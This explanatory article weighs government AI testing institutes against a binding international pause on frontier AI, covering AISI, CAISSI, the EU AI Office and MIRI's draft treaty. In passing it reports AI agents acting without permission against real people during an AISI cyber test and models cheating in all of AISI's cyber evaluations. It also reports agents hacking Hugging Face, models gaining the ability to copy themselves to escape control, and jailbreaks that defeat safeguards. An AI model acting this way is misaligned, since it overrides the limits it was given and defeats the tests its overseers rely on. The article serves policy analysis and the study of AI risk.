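# Government AI evaluation bodies or a binding international pause: which reduces risk more

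## Government testing and an international pause: what each one is

Government testing and a binding international pause are two strategies for reducing the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the first, a government pays a specialist institute to examine models, preferably before their public release, and gradually improves the institute's methods and access while AI development continues. In the second, states sign a binding agreement to stop training AI beyond a set limit, either for a fixed time or until they meet certain conditions. The UK and the US founded the first testing institutes in November 2023, but no binding international pause on AI has existed.

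### The dangers in view

Supporters of each strategy worry about misuse, loss of control and races between rivals. Misuse means that someone uses a model to carry out an attack they couldn't have managed without it, such as a biological, chemical or cyber attack.

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed "Zero Energy", its hardest cyber test, which simulates the network of a fictional company with sensitive research. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to build the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. The simulated company had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block such requests, so the result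 measures ability but does not predict how an attack on a guarded network would go. AISI still called the result a minimum estimate of the models' ability, because they did original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

Evidence on chemical misuse is thinner. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were about 50% accurate in general and about 67% at best. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. These results show what models know and whether they refuse, but they don't show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help.

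Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Much of the current concern is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read to a parliamentary committee from a letter in which AISI said that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it remained highly uncertain. AISI also warned in the letter, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that nobody has reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be enough for much more capable systems. AISI's view is an expert judgement about a trend that no test has yet measured.

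A race is destabilising when companies or states hurry and skimp on safety because they fear a rival will win. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top national priority, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The main danger of a race is that it makes the other two dangers worse, because a developer that expects to lose by waiting has less reason to fix the problems its own tests reveal.

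Testing helps most directly with misuse. If testers find that a model can help with an attack, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back, and the government can warn the likely targets. Testers can also look for signs of a coming loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself or evade oversight, but finding such an ability doesn't show anyone how to control it. Testing does little about races beyond giving rivals some shared facts.

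A pause, by contrast, does more to prevent loss of control than misuse. If everyone complies, nobody builds a more capable system that people might fail to control, and nobody has to fear that a rival is building one. It does less about misuse because it covers only models that do not exist yet. A treaty that capped training tomorrow would leave GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability unchanged.

### Evaluation bodies and their powers

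An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluation body is a state institute that runs these tests on frontier models. Testing before a model's public release is usually called pre-deployment testing. An evaluation body differs from a regulator, which can give orders, although one institution can be both. It also differs from the private evaluation firms that AI companies hire, since the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them.

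**The AI Security Institute (UK, November 2023).** AISI began as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It describes itself as a research organisation that tests leading AI systems before and after launch and tells policymakers what it finds. Its research includes cyber misuse, safeguards, and AI systems' ability to do their own AI research or evade attempts to control them.

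AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective but point out that it relies on the goodwill of developers, and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The request lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report on 11 October that the administration had reversed it. AISI's access to models therefore depends on both the companies' willingness and the government of the country where they are based.

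**The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (US, November 2023).** CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission towards competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It took its present name in autumn 2026. "Super Intelligence" in the name means AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use the phrase for the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence. Researchers, by contrast,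 use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, which is what campaigners want to ban.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISSI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not on that list. CAISSI is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It can examine some models without anyone's agreement. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the Chinese company Z.ai had published for anyone to download. Its position has since weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent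 leader, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Executive Order 14409, issued in the United States in June 2026, set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this overlap because no outsider can catch a mistake. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to models that meet the standard before they go to selected "trusted partners". Participation is voluntary, and The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order authorises no mandatory licence or clearance for releasing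 a model. Officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

**The European AI Office (EU, 2024).** The European Commission created the Office in early 2024 to help enforce the EU's AI Act, which came into force that August. It is the only body here that can legally enforce its requests. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act allow the Commission, acting through the Office, to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so there is little record of how these powers work in practice. They also apply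 only to the EU market, so a developer that stays out of it can continue training models.

**The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (November 2024).** This group of government bodies works on testing methods and has no authority over developers. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits the American centre with founding it. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until a meeting in San Diego, after which the UK government announced the new name and Britain's role as coordinator in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member, which matters far more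 for anything like a pause than for agreeing on test methods.

### Compute, training and inference

Proposals for a pause usually use compute, the chips and processing that AI needs, to define what would stop. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Fine-tuning is smaller-scale training of an existing model. Inference is running a finished model, as when it answers a question or works through a task.

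The size of a training run is the number of operations it performs, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A common threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years, to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice. Compute is an appealing measure because a large run needs many chips at once, and people can count chips more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. However, the same threshold can have very different legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, training above 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that a model carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties. In the American bill described below, the threshold determines which models developers would have to stop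 training.

### Binding international pauses, and what they are not

A binding international pause is a legal agreement between states to stop training AI beyond a set limit. Four variables define any particular version.

- What stops. The agreement may halt training runs above a compute limit, the production of advanced chips, or a class of system, such as AI that can improve itself. A compute limit is the easiest to write down. A limit on chips also hits harmless uses, and a class of system comes closest to the real danger but is hard to define before anyone has built it.
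- For how long. The term may be fixed, or may last until something happens.
- For whom. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they must then bind their own companies through domestic law. States that stay out are free to continue.
- What ends it. This may be a date, a vote of the parties, or proof that some condition holds, for example that developers can control the next generation of systems.

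A bill before the US Congress shows how one country might write these choices into law. The Standard reports that Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the House on 24 September 2026, a day after Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a corresponding proposal in the Senate. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. The bill does not directly require the technology to have become safer before the pause ends.

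The same bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or that could wipe out humanity or strip it of power. Bans, pauses and the voluntary halts that companies announce differ in nearly every respect, though people often treat them as the same.

| | What stops | For how long | Who must comply | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
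| A company's own pause | Whatever the company chooses, perhaps a single training run | As long as it likes | That company | Its own decision |
| A national moratorium, such as the House bill | Training, fine-tuning and new releases above 10²⁵ operations | No fixed term | Developers under one country's law | A full staff and safety rules at the new department |
| A binding international pause | Whatever the parties agree to limit | A fixed term, or until conditions hold | Every state that joins, and its developers | The date or condition in the agreement |
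| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Systems that surpass people in most fields | Indefinitely | One country or many | Repeal |

A pause addresses a race between states only if it is international. A company that stops alone may let a competitor take the lead, and critics of an American slowdown make the same argument about a country that stops alone.

### What exists in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, government testing has working institutions. AISI receives models before release and publishes results, the European AI Office has powers it has barely had time to use, and CAISSI exists but has gone quiet. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties for a pause, but none is in force, and neither American bill has left committee. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill by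 the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, and that the government answered that this was not the right approach. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The four guardrails he proposes in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. None would halt training, and the compact would be closer to an international version of the testing strategy.

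### Two meanings of "reduces risk more"

Comparing the two strategies can mean comparing their total effects or their marginal effects. The total effects are how much risk would fall if governments tested models as well as supporters of testing hope, and how much it would fall if states agreed to a pause and kept to it. The marginal effects are how much risk would fall if one more pound, hour or vote went to either strategy.

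The option with the larger total effect may not be the best use of additional money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause which states kept would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that excellent testing would lower it by 2. If £10 million of diplomacy and campaigning raised the chance of such a pause by one twentieth of a percentage point, the expected gain would be 0.0005 × 10, or 0.005 points. If the same money brought testing one hundredth of the way from its present state to excellence, the gain would be 0.01 × 2, or 0.02 points, four times as much. But if the money raised the chance of a pause by half a percentage point, the gain would be 0.05 points, and the pause would be the better use of it. Two people can therefore agree about the dangers of AI and the merits of a pause, yet disagree about where to spend the next £10 million because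 they differ over how much it would influence governments.

The comparison also depends on which resource is being used. Funding can hire engineers at AISI fairly directly, but no obvious amount of money would secure a treaty. A vote in Congress could move the House bill out of committee, but it could not bind China. An hour of a prime minister's time may be more useful in negotiations than in any of a testing institute's work.

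Spending on one strategy also affects the prospects of the other. Burnham relied on AISI's letter when he called for an international accord, so funding testers may help produce evidence that persuades governments to agree to limits. But if a model passes its tests and ministers conclude that the danger is under control, the institute has made a pause less likely. If the tests missed something, it has also added to the risk it was founded to reduce.

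## The case for government evaluation bodies

Supporters of government evaluation bodies argue that a state cannot manage the risks of AI without understanding it, and that the quickest way to understand it is to employ people who can test it. The AI Security Institute says its purpose is "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Ministers also make an economic argument. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the government's plans for growth through AI would be impossible unless it could mitigate the risks, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). On this view, testing allows AI development to continue safely.

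The idea also has supporters outside the British government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who wrote in a personal capacity, want AISI to anchor a wider British AI testing industry. In the United States, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish the American testing centre in law and authorise its funding.

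The case for government evaluation bodies consists of five claims: testers find flaws that developers can fix, governments learn things that companies might not tell them, testing methods improve with use, governments can set up these bodies now without a treaty, and the cost is small. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, an evaluation body might be cheap and quick to set up but find nothing important.

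### What AISI has to work with

Most of the evidence comes from AISI, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about $10 million. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has allotted it £240 million from a research budget that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year (DSIT, 2026). That average is about 0.4% of the £15.5 billion that the department and its public bodies spent in 2025–26.

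In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread over the same four years, the extra money would raise the average to £90 million a year.

AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion, although it shares those machines with other researchers.

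The institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. By October 2025 the total had passed 30, according to the AI minister Kanishka Narayan's answer to an MP in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). DSIT still gave the total as "more than 30" in July 2026, so the current number is probably higher. The total doesn't show how thoroughly AISI tested each model, because a brief check counts the same as months of work.

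### One evaluation from start to finish

The test on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into, shows how an evaluation works. Testers first need access to the model, and OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tests models with some safeguards switched off, because testers learn little about whether a model can attack a network if it refuses to try.

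The testers also need a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, what they would try to do and how AI could help them. In Zero Energy, an attacker enters a company's network to reach its confidential research. In biology, the worry may be someone with no scientific training who wants to work with a dangerous virus.

The kind of test depends on the threat model. To test whether a model could attack a network, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network in which the model could act on its own. To test how much a model could help an untrained person, AISI ran a human uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model's help with people who don't. It asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions (a protocol) for recovering a virus. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing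 a feasible protocol compared with people using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9.

Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that about 54% of the AI group did. Writing workable instructions is also easier than carrying them out in a laboratory.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out a model's full ability. They may give the model software tools, remove its safety filters, or let it work for longer. These choices can greatly change the result. In late 2024, the best add-on software raised the success rate of leading models on a standard programming test by almost 40%. AISI also repeats most tasks ten times per model, because a model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt.

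GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy test with only about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said his staff had expected the test to last much longer.

AISI shares its findings with the developer, but outsiders see little of that exchange. Narayan told Parliament in January 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After the Zero Energy result became public, OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests and required extra security vetting for wider access. It is unclear whether AISI's findings prompted these measures.

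AISI advises ministers and publishes what it considers safe to publish. Andy Burnham saw the Zero Energy findings before his parliamentary appearance on 30 November, and the public saw them the next day. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, then warned organisations that any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. It told them to disconnect systems that didn't need to be online. Peter Haigh, one of the centre's officials, acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent.

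### Testers find flaws that developers can fix

Computer Weekly quoted Narayan as saying the aim was to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". AISI's main example is its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its testers tried to get dangerous biological information out of the companies' models and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. AISI says it helped fix critical vulnerabilities through such work.

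Safeguards have improved since AISI began testing them. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. But developers also test and improve their own safeguards, so this comparison doesn't show how much AISI contributed. AISI has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

The claim depends on tests revealing dangerous flaws, and on developers knowing how to repair them and doing so even if it delays a release. The repairs must also last, which is a particular problem for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards.

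### Governments learn things that companies might not tell them

A company selling a model has reasons to present it as safe, and may exaggerate its abilities to impress investors. A government with its own testers can check these claims. Narayan said that AISI was building "scientific capability inside government", so that officials could understand these systems as they evolved. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

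AISI has also produced findings that no single company was well placed to supply. In 2026 it tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and judged their cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It estimated that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This matters to a minister deciding what to do about a dangerous closed model, because even if that model is kept off the market, a similar one may be free to download a few months later.

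AISI is less independent when it assesses AI that builds better AI. The letter Burnham read from, signed by AISI's directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, drew on information from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as AISI's own research. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the letter cited Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The directors acknowledged that many of their statistics were the developers' own estimates. They also warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

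AISI's knowledge is independent only where companies let its staff examine the models directly. The case for government evaluation bodies assumes that companies will show testers the same models their own researchers use, early enough for the findings to be useful.

### Testing methods improve with use

Measurements become more useful when testers repeat them. AISI first found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI has seen even faster progress in the strongest models since then. An institute founded in 2026 would have lacked the earlier results needed to detect this acceleration.

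Testers also build on one another's tools and findings. In April 2024 AISI published Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use, including the American one. AISI has since published a method for running elicitation experiments and, in July 2026, a warning that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Each of these publications makes it easier for later testers to avoid a known mistake.

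Supporters expect this work to lead to better laws. If testers could reliably measure how much a model helps an untrained person make a weapon, a law could base its rules on that instead of the size of a training run. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards for developers within weeks, covering monitoring advanced models, being open about automated research, and managing risk.

Individual tests go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and found on first using it that the strongest models could already solve it. Evaluation bodies do accumulate software, trained staff and a record of past results. The case for these bodies assumes that these resources improve at least as quickly as the models do, and that legislators will use the results when they write rules.

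### Governments can build the institutes now

Britain opened AISI without waiting for a treaty or even a new law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, many of which had British help. AISI has recruited technical specialists even though it pays less than private companies, and Burnham has now offered AISI's expertise to other governments. By contrast, a binding pause could not have its full effect until rival states agreed to it.

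The voluntary arrangement makes this speed possible, but it also creates a weakness. When an MP asked in October 2025 how mandatory testing before release would affect public safety, Narayan answered that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, later told a minister that AISI's analysis had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the government should reconsider its voluntary approach.

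Supporters of testing can accept that criticism and still favour starting with voluntary access, since Parliament can add legal powers later. But they have to assume that developers will keep cooperating in the meantime and that the institutes will be ready before the most dangerous models arrive.

### Testing costs little

AISI's budget is small compared with the damage it might help to prevent. Spending £66 million a year on AISI would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a £100 billion disaster by 0.066 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,500. The £100 billion figure is invented, but a much smaller loss would still justify the spending if testing reduced the risk by a little more.

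Evaluations are likely to become more expensive. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", because low-budget tests can underestimate what a model does with more computing. Testing also creates risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AI agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

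The claim depends on money being the main downside, but the harm from a falsely reassuring test could be far larger than AISI's budget. The arithmetic also supports many other inexpensive measures, including hiring diplomats to negotiate a pause.

### The argument from uncertainty

Governments do not know how dangerous the next generation of AI will be. Stopping development may needlessly sacrifice large benefits, while continuing may allow a catastrophe. Supporters of testing therefore argue for gathering information first. Testing lets a government delay its choice and still order a halt if the results are bad. Narayan summarized this view when he praised AISI for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of policy.

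An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would cost £200 billion if it is dangerous, and stopping it would cost £10 billion whether or not it is. Assume the test never labels a safe model dangerous.

| What the government does | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Carries on without testing | £20 billion |
| Stops without testing | £10 billion |
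| Follows a perfect test | £1 billion |
| Follows a test that misses 10% of dangerous models | £2.9 billion |
| Follows a test that misses 50% of dangerous models | £10.5 billion |

If *m* is the share of dangerous models that are not halted after testing, the average loss from following the test is 1 + 19*m* billion pounds. This is lower than the £10 billion cost of stopping immediately only when *m* is below 9/19, or about 47%, so the test has to lead to a halt for at least 53% of dangerous models.

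A government that ignores a bad result is no safer than one whose testers missed the danger. If testers catch 80% of dangerous models but governments and companies act on only 60% of the warnings, they stop just 48% of them, and stopping everything would have been better. The quality of the tests and the willingness to act on them multiply, so a weakness in either can defeat the case for evaluation bodies.

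Supporters of testing can reply that stopping everything is unrealistic without an international agreement. If the alternative is carrying on without testing, even the test that misses half of dangerous models almost halves the average loss, from £20 billion to £10.5 billion. Much of the disagreement about evaluation bodies is therefore about what governments would do without them.

Test results are useful only if they arrive while the government can still act on them. If a model becomes dangerous during training or while a company is using it internally, a test shortly before release comes too late. A pause also preserves options, since a government can restart development more easily than it can undo a catastrophe. The case for testing is strongest when dangers develop gradually and leave warning signs.

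### Whether measuring a danger does anything about it

Advocates of a pause reply that measuring a danger does not remove it. For example, AISI tests whether models can complete the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, which could help an AI system escape human control. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, so models kept improving while AISI tested them. In a House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister said AISI's findings would inform existing regulators. A peer responded with AISI's own warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

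Supporters of testing answer that people can use measurements to decide where to act. A developer can repair a safeguard only after someone finds the weakness, and the National Cyber Security Centre could use AISI's results to make its warning more urgent. Evaluation bodies can also fund research into solutions. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend, had chosen 60 projects by February 2026 and raised £27 million with its partners. Governments would need measurements for a pause too, since they would have to decide which systems to stop and when it was safe to resume.

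This answer is weaker for loss of control than for misuse, because AISI told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". If testers found that a new model could escape human control and nobody knew how to prevent it, the only safe response would be to stop training it and shut it down. AISI can't order a company to do either, so its warning would help only if a minister or chief executive was willing to halt the work while competitors carried on.

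## The case for a binding international pause

Supporters of a binding pause want states to agree in advance on a halt that applies to everyone, so that stopping does not depend on whether one minister or chief executive acts on a warning while rivals carry on.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted a full treaty. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, made the case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI, a campaign group led by Andrea Miotti, and PauseAI, a protest movement, also want an international ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank whose president is Anthony Aguirre, wants governments to halt the most dangerous kinds of AI development.

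### The argument step by step

These groups differ over the details but share most of this argument:

1. Developers are making AI more capable faster than anyone is learning to make it safe.
2. If people lose control of an AI far more capable than they are, they will not get a second attempt, so they cannot learn from the mistake.
3. No company or country can stop alone without handing the lead to a rival.
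4. Voluntary limits give way under competition.
5. Therefore states need a binding rule that covers everyone, and they need it before anybody has shown that a particular system is dangerous.

The claim that safety is falling behind rests on how developers make AI. Training sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), points out that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stopping models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. It concludes that developers won't learn to control superintelligence before they build it. Experts disagree about how likely disaster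 is. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task.

The case for a pause treats loss of control differently from other AI dangers because it could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted attacks, mass unemployment or even wars over AI and learn from them, but could not learn from its own extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Scher and colleagues argue that the case does not need such certainty, because governments accept nothing close to a 10% risk of catastrophe in fields such as nuclear power. But a 10% risk supports a pause only if the pause would remove much of that risk without creating dangers of similar size.

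PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* argues that competition discourages safety because a country that neglects it keeps most of the benefit of moving fast, while the whole world bears the consequences. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but didn't restrain anyone else, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses from 2025, though AISI later found that Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, which is consistent with the six-month estimate.

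The same incentives make voluntary promises fragile, since a company that keeps its promise may lose to one that does not. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. In *Statement*, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), responded that AI companies had "already lost control of their products" and could not be trusted to regulate themselves. The hack is good evidence that a leading company failed to contain its agents, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people could investigate afterwards and tighten their controls.

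### Which claims carry the weight

Many opponents of a pause accept the claims about competition but argue that if nobody can safely stop alone, the US should race ahead and slow its rivals down. Competition explains why a limit would have to bind everyone, but it does not show that states must impose the limit before they see clear evidence of danger.

The urgency comes from irreversibility and from an assumption the numbered argument leaves out, that nobody can reliably recognise a dangerous system in time. If tests could give a dependable early warning, states could sign a treaty now and let a test result trigger the halt. Scher and colleagues reject that option because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for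 another warning shot".

Even if tests were perfect, a pause would be easier to enforce if it began before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Until then, a treaty only has to stop large training runs, but afterwards it must also control inference on the finished model. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper that builds on MIRI's draft, governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips capable of running the model. The number of chips is also growing, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) cites forecasts that AI computing power will increase tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A test that detects danger only in a finished model may therefore come too late for the easiest kind of pause.

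This argument also creates a problem for pause advocates. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. Anthropic's estimate that Claude does a growing share of the company's research suggests this may have changed. If so, a treaty signed now might need to restrict what existing models do, as well as the training of new ones.

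Critics of a long pause usually deny either that safety research will keep lagging behind AI capabilities or that a serious failure would be irreversible. Some hope that AI systems will do the safety research themselves. OpenAI disbanded a team working towards this, and a team at Anthropic is pursuing the same goal. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

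Other critics expect society to build defences as AI improves, as it has with most technologies. One reply is that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper than the defence. This reply and the previous one show only that the hopeful plans could fail, not that the critics are wrong. That is enough for someone who thinks a single failure would be final, but not for someone who expects to see smaller failures first.

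### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. The fifteen articles borrow from arms-control agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. MIRI describes the draft's numerical limits as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

Under Articles I to III, states would promise not to build superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The US and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other states could join it later. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its head could change the limits for thirty days without the Council's approval.

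Article IV limits training by counting operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run beforehand, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

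The ban starts at 10²⁴ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act and the American House bill. It would have stopped DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and the Technical Body could authorise larger training runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but chose to limit training operations because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

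Under Articles V to VII, each state would have 120 days to find every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, and place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. According to the paper's calculations, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could not easily carry out a prohibited run.

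Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and states would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement. Operators would have to switch off any monitored chips whose use inspectors could not check. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on how well inspections work, and Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

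Articles VIII and IX restrict research because better methods would gradually make a limit on operations ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once needed two years on 16 H100s would need about 27 days. A sudden breakthrough could be worse. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven.

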